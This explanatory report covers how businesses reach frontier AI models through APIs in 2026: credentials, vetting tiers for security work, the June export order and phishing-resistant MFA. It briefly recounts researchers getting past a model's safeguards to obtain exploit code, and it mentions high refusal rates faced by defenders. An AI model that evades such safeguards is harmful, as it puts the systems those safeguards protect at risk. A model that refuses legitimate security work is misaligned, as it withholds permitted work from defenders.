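# Enterprise API access to frontier AI models: identity checks, authentication rules and customer-specific deployments

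## How does a business reach a frontier model, and what can go wrong?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Most businesses that use a frontier model do so through an API (application programming interface), without having a copy of the model. Their software sends text to the model on someone else's computers and receives text back. During 2026, the companies that sell this access added more security conditions: proof of who the customer is, stronger logins, credentials that expire within days or minutes, records of what customers ask, and sometimes a serving environment for a single customer.

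Providers can set these conditions because they keep the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that makes up a trained model. A developer can either publish the weights or keep them and answer requests. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) calls the second arrangement "restricted API and hosted access", in which users reach the model only through a controlled interface, so the provider can limit access and monitor use. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own machines, where the provider cannot suspend their account or read logs of their use. The model also runs without any filters the provider applies to its own copy, and further training can remove the model's built-in refusals.

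*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which the nonprofit AI evaluator METR compares twelve developers' policies, states that safeguards on a deployed model work only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. Hosted access lets the provider check, refuse or record a request at several points, but it blocks nothing by itself.

### One request, from program to model and back

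Suppose a bank's program uses Claude to summarise contracts. The program sends each contract's text to Anthropic's servers with a credential. The simplest credential in Anthropic's *Authentication* documentation is an API key, a fixed secret string that the program sends with every request. The server cannot distinguish the bank's program from any other program that sends the same key, so anyone who has the key can use the account unless the bank has restricted the network addresses from which the key works. If the key has expired, the server rejects the request with an error.

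The server also has to identify which part of the customer's account the request belongs to. Anthropic divides an account into workspaces, and the bank might keep one for contract work and another for its security team. Some permissions apply to a single workspace. For example, a vetted customer can get looser limits on security work under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and the customer's administrator turns on those looser limits separately for each workspace.

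The customer must then stay within rate limits. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute (a token is a short chunk of text). They apply to the whole organisation, and a program that exceeds one gets an error and is told how long to wait. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Rate limits* page listed reducing misuse as one purpose of the limits. The current *Rate limits* page also mentions preventing unintentional overspending and sharing capacity fairly. The limits are a crude defence against misuse because they cap how much a customer sends, regardless of what it asks. A large bank needs a cap so high that a thief with its key could misuse the model a good deal without reaching it.

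The safeguards do look at content, and they act at several points rather than only between the rate limit and the model. Anthropic combines classifiers, which are automated filters that look for signs of prohibited use, with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. A classifier can block an exchange while it is happening. Safety training changes which requests the model will answer. Offline monitoring examines stored traffic, possibly long after the customer has received the answer, so it can lead to a suspended account but cannot prevent that answer.

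How much of the record a provider keeps after the model replies varies by model and contract. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that all prompts and outputs are kept for 30 days on every platform, and those that Anthropic's classifiers flag as violations for up to two years. Customers can also keep their own logs.

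### Who runs each step

A customer that buys directly from Anthropic deals with Anthropic at each of these points. Many businesses buy through a cloud company instead, often because they already have a contract, a billing arrangement and a login system there. Anthropic sells Claude both directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which makes it a convenient case for comparison.

| Route to Claude | Checks the credential | Sets rate limits | Runs the model | Handles prompts and outputs |
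|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed version | Google | Google | Google | Google, which shares them with Anthropic for some models |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic, which reviews flagged content |

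The two Amazon routes have similar names but differ in who runs the model. In Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) checks credentials and sends the bill, while Anthropic operates everything else. In Bedrock, AWS operates the whole service. According to AWS's *Data protection* documentation, the model's developer delivers the model, and AWS copies the software that runs it into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls, with one account per developer in each region. The developer cannot access these accounts, so it cannot see the logs or customers' prompts.

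Microsoft's arrangement is closer to the first of Amazon's. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose between Microsoft's data centres and Anthropic's own infrastructure, but Anthropic operates the model in both. Google sells one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. Google sets the quotas and governs data handling for the version it manages, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

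On some of these routes, the company that built the model and designed its safeguards does not see the traffic. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* policy, AWS stores all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock for up to 30 days, has its own staff carry out any human review, and passes nothing to Anthropic. By contrast, Google customers who want Claude Fable 5 have to agree to share their data with Anthropic.

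Anthropic restricts its programme for security professionals on Bedrock because, it says, Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. This seems to conflict with AWS's description of its own reviewers. Most likely, AWS's human review covers only the Fable models named in its policy, while the security programme runs on other Claude models.

OpenAI's models follow the same pattern. When classifiers flag traffic on Bedrock, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days and does not share it with OpenAI. When a customer buys OpenAI models from Microsoft, Microsoft stores and processes the data in its cloud to provide the service and look for abuse.

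### A person at a console, a program at the API

Every route provides access through an administration console and an API. The console is a website where employees log in to create keys, add colleagues, set spending caps and turn on permissions. Programs send their requests to the API, perhaps thousands an hour, many of them at night when no employee is present.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires two or more kinds of proof to log in, such as a password and a physical device. It suits the console, where a person is present to touch the device, but not a program that runs unattended. With an ordinary API key, an employee passes the MFA check once and copies the new key into the program's settings. The program then needs no further MFA check for as long as the key works. Keys created in Anthropic's console can last three hours, thirty days or, if the organisation allows it, forever.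 Even if a company requires MFA of all its staff, someone who finds a key can therefore use the account's capacity. For example, a developer who puts a key in the code of a web page has published it, because any visitor can read that code.

The API needs a different kind of control, one that makes the credential less worth stealing. With Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a program proves where it is running and collects a token that expires within minutes. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced a separate interactive login for developers who call the API by hand, so that neither they nor their programs need a fixed key.

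The console still matters for API security because an intruder who takes over an administrator's login can create new credentials. Anthropic therefore asks members of its security programme both to use MFA, which protects the console login, and to replace API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works.

### Four threats

Four things can go wrong, and people can easily assume that a control built to prevent one of them also prevents another. The examples here are invented.

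A verified customer may still misuse the model. For example, an employee of an approved security-testing firm could log in properly with genuine credentials and ask the model to break into a company that never hired the firm.

An outsider may use a customer's stolen credentials. For example, a criminal finds a hospital's API key in a public code repository and uses the hospital's account to write malicious software. The harmful requests could be identical to the dishonest tester's, but the provider's records list them under an innocent customer's account.

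Someone, such as a rival company, may copy the model's abilities by sending it millions of questions through ordinary accounts and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Each question may look harmless on its own. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has security measures against large-scale extraction of its models' reasoning. In a policy passage reproduced by METR, xAI describes such extraction as highly effective for reproducing advanced capabilities with far less computation.

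Someone may also steal the weights, for example by breaking into a data centre's network and copying the files. The thief then has the model without any of the controls on the request path. METR describes a range of possible thieves, from insiders and opportunists to the best-resourced state operations.

| Control | Misuse by a verified customer | Stolen credentials | Copying through outputs | Theft of weights |
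|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| MFA | No | Yes, at the console | No | No |
| Short-lived credentials | No | Yes, at the API | No | No |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Isolated deployment | No | Partly | No | Partly |

A "yes" in the table means the control is aimed at the threat, whether or not it works well. An identity check is only partly aimed at copying, because it makes opening many accounts under false names harder but does not prevent a real company from asking many questions. Isolation can help against stolen credentials if the model answers only on the customer's private network. Its value against weight theft depends on how well the separate environment protects its copy of the model, and each additional environment with a copy is another place the weights could be stolen from.

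The column for weight theft is almost empty because the table covers conditions that concern customers and their traffic, and the weights never travel along the request path. The weights are protected by the security of whoever stores them, which on Bedrock includes AWS. The version of Anthropic's safety policy that METR quotes requires the company to document how its models meet its security standard even in a partner's environment. Providers also use MFA for their own staff to protect the weights, but a customer's MFA doesn't protect them.

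### Why the conditions tightened in 2026

The stricter rules arrived with models that are good at hacking, and the terms of sale link the two fairly directly. AWS's *Data retention* rules let a Bedrock customer run Claude Opus 4.8 with nothing stored, but require the same customer to accept storage and possible human review for Claude Fable 5 unless it obtains an exemption. Under Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, the company logs prompts to most of its own models only when a classifier finds something suspicious, but it logs all traffic to models that it designates as "Advanced AI". That group always includes Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. It includes recent versions of Claude Opus only when a customer uses them under Anthropic's cyber programme, which permits security work that the ordinary safeguards block.

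The risk of hacking pushes providers towards identity checks because all security capabilities are dual use, as Anthropic notes in describing its safeguards for Claude Fable. A tester with a signed contract and a thief may use identical words to ask a model to turn a software flaw into a working attack. A filter that checks only the words has to block both requests or allow both. Anthropic set a larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for its other models, and a larger margin also tends to block more legitimate work. If the provider knows who is asking, it can relax the filter for the tester alone.

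But an approved customer's credentials then become more valuable to a thief, because they give access to a less restricted model. Providers have since set conditions on credentials. Customers who use Claude Mythos through Microsoft Foundry are to authenticate with tokens that typically last an hour instead of API keys. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys even at the lowest level of its security programme, and will require a form of MFA that a fake login page cannot capture.

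## Who is let in, and how do providers check?

Opening an ordinary account requires an email address, an IP address (the network address a request comes from) and a registration form, according to *The Fable Fiasco* from the R Street Institute, a US think tank. For most models and most work, that is still roughly the whole procedure. Since 2025, providers have also required vetting, first for access to certain models and then for security work that safeguards would otherwise block.

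### How vetting began

OpenAI started with a document check called Verified Organization, introduced in April 2025. A business unlocked advanced models once someone submitted a government ID from a country that OpenAI's API supports. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that one ID could verify only one organisation within 90 days, and that some organisations might not qualify. Singh reported in *Business Standard* that OpenAI's stated aim was to reduce unsafe use. The 90-day limit made it harder to open several accounts with one passport, but an ID reveals little about the business behind an account, and a determined group could recruit more people with passports.

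The current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* are tighter. One person may verify only one account or organisation, and the rules do not mention this limit resetting after 90 days. Further attempts can lead to a block. The ID must be a physical original, and OpenAI may also ask for a selfie. Some products also require a business check. The customer gives its legal name and address, plus a tax or registration number if asked, and OpenAI may compare these with official records.

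Vetting for security work began in 2026. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Government agencies went through the same vetting as companies, a source told Axios for *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

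Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic itself, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

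In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, from sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were chosen because a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were also given access.

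Anthropic picked organisations whose software many people depend on, while OpenAI took applications from anyone who could show that they did defensive work. A small firm that tests the networks of local clinics might meet OpenAI's criterion but probably not Anthropic's, because an attack on the firm's own code would be unlikely to reach 100 million people.

Both schemes then grew. In August OpenAI reorganised its programme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers called Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first covered only the company's less powerful models. On 6 October Anthropic expanded the program to three tiers and merged Glasswing into it.

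### Anthropic's three tiers

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
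| Evidence | Proof of identity, a description of the work, a declaration of security controls | The same, with more controls, plus proof of a testing record | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | No target |
| US government's part | None stated | None stated | Takes part in the review of every application |

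A red team carries out penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner commissions to find its weaknesses, and often imitates a particular kind of attacker. Specialized Access is for red teams whose targets include flight systems, power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Most power grid operators are defending systems, so Anthropic directs them to Defense Access; running a grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

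All three tiers include the same models, including Mythos. The tier determines how much security work the safeguards allow. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails) and the mass destruction of data. Approval does not change the safeguards for other fields, such as biology.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the kind of applicant. A company's in-house team has to show that its employer takes security seriously, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an audited standard for managing information security) or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, give its headcount, and have certified testers, published work or a redacted report from an internal test. A government red team doesn't have to show evidence of a security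 programme but must meet the other requirements.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself in a public registry or on a certifier's website, and a LinkedIn profile or screenshot is usually not enough. But it cannot look up everything it asks for. In-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and every organisation attests to its own security controls. The vetting can therefore establish fairly well that a testing team exists and has a record, but at this stage Anthropic largely takes it on trust that future tests will have the owner's permission.

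The seat limits discourage casual sharing. In Anthropic's console, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit of 75 or 25, and if the total exceeds it, all of the organisation's workspaces lose the special access until the total comes down. A company may add only members of the team named in its application.

### A small testing firm applies

A hypothetical six-person firm tests the networks of dental practices and small manufacturers. It registered as a company three years ago, and two of its testers hold the OSCP, a practical certificate in offensive security.

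The firm wants Red Team Access, which requires an API or Enterprise account. The cheaper Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. An administrator of the account must submit the application, preferably from an email address at the firm's own domain. The administrator has a passport ready, and a phone in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie, and enters the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The firm describes its work and declares that it has the security controls for the tier, which include strong logins, devices the firm controls and background checks on staff.

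Then it has to prove its record. A testing firm needs just one of these in its own name:

- an accreditation such as CREST
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams
- a recent credit for finding a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities
- a listing as an organisation that may assign CVE numbers

This firm has none of them. It can use a route for smaller firms instead, which requires four documents or sets of documents together:

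- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services, for which its own website will do
- offensive security certificates for at least two testers
- a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A consultant who works alone could not use this route, because it requires two certified testers. They could still qualify if the CVE catalogue credited their company with a recent discovery.

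The firm gets Defense Access while Anthropic reviews its application, provided it meets the conditions for that tier. The review should take two weeks but currently takes longer. In the meantime, the firm can use Claude to analyse malware, investigate an incident on its own network or check whether a reported flaw in its own software is real. It may also hunt for flaws under a bug bounty scheme, as long as it isn't doing so for a client. It can't use Claude for penetration tests or exploit writing until Anthropic approves it for the higher tier. If Anthropic turns down the application, the firm keeps Defense Access and can reapply after seven days.

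Even full approval would not let this firm test a dental practice's network, because by default every tier covers only an organisation's own code, products and systems. Work for customers needs a separate application, which has a target turnaround of about one week. In it, the firm explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a named company officer signs the application. The firm can apply as soon as it holds any tier, so the two reviews might overlap. Serving clients without this approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

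Anthropic has vetted the firm but knows nothing about the dentists. If a client could type its own requests, the firm would be giving a less restricted model to someone nobody had checked. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) identifies direct access as the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to steer it.

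The rules for client work follow this reasoning closely. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff operate Claude and the client sees only deliverables the staff have reviewed. It also accepts defensive products that use the model in the background for a fixed purpose, provided the firm agrees to data retention. Products that let customers prompt the model are not yet eligible.

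### OpenAI's rules, and buying through a cloud

At OpenAI, an enterprise fills in a form, which an administrator must approve and submit. Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the contact on the form to check the business. OpenAI then does its own review and decides which tier, models and accounts to approve, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. After approval, the looser safeguards apply only once the customer's administrator switches them on for particular people or projects.

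OpenAI's tiers differ mainly in which models refuse less. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but customers with only Blue get the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest general model. Daybreak Red reduces refusals on Astra too and adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red, and OpenAI verifies the customer's security setup before allowing access.

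| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a higher tier | More kinds of security work on the same models | Fewer refusals on stronger models, plus specialised cyber models |
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Daybreak Blue only |
| Published evidence rules | A list of documents for each kind of applicant | General topics: the organisation, its security skills, its planned work |
| Extra approval at the top | Specialized Access, reviewed with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, approved model by model |
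| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service or product | A separate partner programme |

The invented testing firm would find it harder to tell in advance what OpenAI's terms allow. OpenAI allows tests on systems that a customer does not own if the customer has explicit permission. But its onboarding guide limits Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which are all the firm sells. Its client work would presumably have to go through the Daybreak partner programme, for which OpenAI is gathering interest from companies that build or deliver security services.

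Customers who buy through a cloud company must still pass the developer's vetting. A customer that wants Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock needs OpenAI's approval. Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry apply in Anthropic's portal, where they link their cloud account by running a command that shows they administer it. They may then have to complete further steps on the cloud platform. For the Google-managed version of Claude, they must accept an additional safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model they use. Access to Mythos through a cloud starts about five business days after approval.

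### Restrictions by country, and the order of 12 June

OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries and territories on its supported list. It introduced this check in 2025, shortly after saying it would remove certain accounts from China and North Korea. The check shows which country issued a person's ID, which may have little to do with who controls the company. OpenAI's newer business check shows where a company is registered. Any examination of the company's owners would fall under the "compliance or risk screening" that OpenAI mentions but does not describe.

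The US government imposed a far broader restriction in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using either version. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, but its other models kept working.

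When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access, the company disabled the models for all customers, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said only that it had to do this to be sure of complying. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, added that the order took effect at once and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The legal scholar Rozenshtein also concluded, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

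This is believable given how accounts work. The R Street Institute points out that the registration form did not ask for nationality. Users can also easily fake their location with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another place. Location would have been the wrong test anyway, because the order also covered, for example, a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

Anthropic had an ID check by then, built with Persona, but an Anthropic engineer said it applied to a small subset of users. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* notes that in most US states a driving licence doesn't show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get one. A passport would not have settled every case either. The export rules don't count lawful US residents as foreign nationals, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so some people with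 foreign passports remained eligible.

Business customers were even harder to sort, because thousands of employees of many nationalities may use software that sends all its requests with one API key. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated agent that could call the two models, and to find out which foreign employees or contractors could reach them indirectly. Only the customer could do most of that work, and it would have taken longer than a Friday evening.

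The R Street Institute goes further and calls compliance "completely impossible", which seems too strong. With a few weeks, Anthropic could have demanded passports and residence papers from a limited group of users. Instead, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June. This relied on a list of approved customers, so Anthropic did not have to sort its whole user base. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it to users worldwide the next day.

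The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do everything in the report. It tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, on the single exploit, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

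It is also doubtful that the law covered this kind of access. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to their home country. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply has not received the technology, because they never see the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that access makes distillation possible, but the essay finds this argument weak because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

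Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on its face, but he too doubted that remote use of a model counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the existing rules did not cover it. The controls ended before this question was settled, so a business outside the United States cannot rule out another sudden loss of access.

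### Objections to the checks

Identity checks create a store of sensitive data. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona to check identities. According to Gizmodo, researchers found earlier in 2026 that Persona had been checking people's biometric data against government watchlists. Discord, a chat service, then dropped its plans to work with the company. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that applicants for Daybreak also have to share extended personal information, which OpenAI describes as a protection against harmful use.

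Anthropic responds that its contract allows Persona to use the data only for verification and for improving its fraud prevention, and requires Persona to delete it within set limits. Anthropic also says it does not train models on the data. The person being verified has not signed the contract containing these promises and cannot inspect it. Employees also have less choice than it appears, because their employer wants the access and they are the ones whose faces are checked.

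Small applicants complain that neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tier, although independent researchers find many serious flaws. Some large organisations get easier terms. OpenAI has promised to approve every verified US government entity for Daybreak Blue, at half the usual price. Mistakes can also be hard to correct, because OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain it in detail. An older version of OpenAI's guidance ruled out retries and appeals for Daybreak altogether. According to that guidance, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a fault in its own verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain access.

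The providers have partly addressed this. Individuals can join the lower tiers, and firms without a well-known accreditation can use Anthropic's four-document route. Enterprise customers that never apply can still scan their own code with Mythos 5 through an Anthropic security product, which returns findings and suggested fixes without giving them direct access to the model. The product doesn't help an independent tester who needs to write an exploit to convince a sceptical client.

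Eligible foreign applicants can still get access later than American ones. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said it planned to expand much further. But when Mythos 5 returned later that month, approved US organisations got it first, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners.

Another question is who should make these decisions. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI states that even a signed contract does not guarantee Daybreak access. A testing firm refused by an AI company mostly has to reapply or try a competitor, whereas a customer refused a bank loan can often complain to a regulator. In the companies' defence, they run the models and would have to deal with the consequences of misuse, and until 2026 no public body offered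 to do the vetting for them.

The June order suggests that government control is not an easy remedy. The Commerce Department issued it in a confidential letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the danger. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

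Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants the process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. Rozenshtein also argues that Congress would have to set standards if the US government intends to switch models on and off. In the meantime, the government has an ongoing role in Specialized Access, and Anthropic's published rules do not specify what officials look for or whether they can veto an applicant. A European company that wants to test a European power grid with the least restricted version of Claude therefore has to pass a review in which the US government takes part.

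## What does mandatory multi-factor authentication protect?

Vetting connects an account to a real person or company at the time of approval, but it can't show who logs in later. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* treats identity proofing, which supports the decision to grant access, as a separate control from the login credential, which protects the account afterward. If the login is weak, a thief who steals one approved person's password can bypass the passport check, the testing certificates and the client references.

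The protection that multi-factor authentication (MFA) adds to a password depends on the type of second factor, because attackers can trick people into handing over some types.

### How a fake page relays a one-time code

An authenticator app and a website share a secret number. Each combines it with the current time to calculate a six-digit code, which usually changes every 30 seconds. A thief who has bought a leaked password can't calculate the code, but can get the account's owner to supply it. An invented example:

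1. An administrator at a hospital receives an email about an unpaid AI bill. The link opens a copy of the provider's login page at a slightly different address.
2. She types her password, and the thief's server immediately enters it on the genuine site.
3. The genuine site asks for a code, so the fake page asks her for one too.
4. She types the code from her phone, and the thief's server forwards it within seconds.
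5. The genuine site accepts it and returns a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. The thief now has that cookie.

The code was correct and had not expired, and its six digits don't show which website she typed them into. A code sent by text message fails in the same way. So does a prompt on her phone asking her to approve the login, because she believes she is logging in and expects the prompt. OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)* lists all three methods for ordinary accounts, alongside passkeys.

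### Why a passkey does not work on the fake page

When the administrator sets up a passkey, her device creates a pair of mathematically linked keys for that one website. The site gets the public key, and the private key stays with her. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge. Her browser adds the address of the page requesting the login. After she touches the device or enters a PIN, the device signs the challenge and the address together with the private key. The site verifies the signature with the public key and checks that the challenge and the address are its own.

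A thief who has fooled the administrator can forward the genuine challenge to the fake page, but the browser still reports the fake page's address. The login normally fails at this point because the device has no passkey for that address. If the device did produce a signature, the genuine site would reject it because it contains the wrong address. A signature captured from an earlier login wouldn't work either, because each login uses a new challenge.

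Passkeys differ in where the private key is kept. A cloud account or password manager copies a synced passkey to the owner's other devices. A synced passkey resists fake login pages as well as a hardware-backed one does, but someone who breaks into the cloud account may be able to copy it. A hardware-backed passkey stays in a physical key that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body for passkeys, nobody can copy or extract a hardware-backed passkey remotely.

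A passkey adds little protection if the older login methods still work. OpenAI lets passkey users on ordinary accounts select "Try another method" and use a password instead. An attacker could use a fake page to tell the user that the passkey has failed and ask for the password and a code. The provider can rule this out only by switching off the weaker methods.

### What ordinary business customers must do

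OpenAI does not require MFA for ordinary API customers. Users can turn it on themselves, but administrators have no setting to enforce it across an API organisation. Anthropic's *Logging in to your Console account* (2026) describes two ordinary ways to log in, a Google account or an emailed link, and mentions no MFA requirement for either. Without one, the login is about as secure as the user's Google account or mailbox.

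Emailed links have a similar relay problem. If someone requests the link on one device and opens it on another, Anthropic displays a code to type into the first device. A thief could presumably request the link, wait for the victim to open it, and use a fake page to ask the victim for the code.

A company that wants to require MFA for its staff can use single sign-on (SSO). Employees log in through the company's own identity system, which confirms their identity to the AI provider, so the company decides which login checks to require. Anthropic's *Set up single sign-on (SSO)* describes SSO as optional. Even after setting it up, an administrator has to turn on a separate setting to stop people from logging in with an emailed link.

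The large cloud providers are stricter about access to their own consoles. Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* (2025) announced that the Azure portal had required MFA for all customers since March 2025. In October 2025, Microsoft began extending the requirement to command-line tools and interfaces that create, change or delete resources. It would therefore cover an employee who sets up a Claude deployment, but apparently not a program that sends prompts to it.

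Google Cloud (2024) planned to require MFA by the end of 2025 for users who log in through an outside identity system, as users at many large companies do, but Google Cloud now lists the date as "To be announced". New organisations that use Google's own passwords get 30 days to turn on MFA.

| Customer, as of early December 2026 | Login requirement | How the provider checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary API | None | Not applicable |
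| Anthropic, ordinary Console | No MFA rule stated; SSO optional | Not applicable |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, individual | Advanced Account Security and a hardware key | Checks the key's model at registration |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red, organisation | Enforced SSO | No method stated |
| Anthropic Defense Access | MFA; phishing-resistant MFA from 15 December | Customer's declaration |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant MFA | Customer's declaration |
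| Anthropic Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant MFA and SSO | Customer's declaration |

Phishing-resistant MFA uses a login method that a fake page can't relay, such as a passkey. Anthropic's published requirements don't specify hardware, so synced passkeys seem to qualify.

### OpenAI's rule for individuals

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced an optional account setting on 30 April for people at particular risk, such as journalists and dissidents. The setting turns off passwords and login codes, so users can sign in only with passkeys or physical keys. It also turns off recovery by email and text message, shortens login sessions and keeps users' conversations out of model training.

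From 1 June, OpenAI required the setting for individuals in Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, who used its most capable and permissive cyber models. Software passkeys were still accepted then. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced that every individual Daybreak account would need a hardware key from 1 September.

OpenAI then moved that date for people who already had access. An earlier version of its help page gave 1 September, but OpenAI now gives 1 October. The requirement applied only to individuals, although Yubico (2026), which makes the YubiKey hardware keys, announced on 1 September that it had begun for "all" members of the programme.

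An individual now needs two secure login methods, and at least one must be a physical key with current certification for FIDO2, the technical standard behind passkeys. When the user registers the key, OpenAI checks signed information the key sends about the key's model. A passkey saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager can serve as the second method but not as the physical key.

A thief who copied the synced passkey might therefore be able to log in without the hardware key. OpenAI has users choose, in a separate step, which hardware key they will use for Daybreak, so it may ask for that key before relaxing any safeguards. OpenAI does not explain in its instructions when this happens.

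### Does the alternative for organisations still exist?

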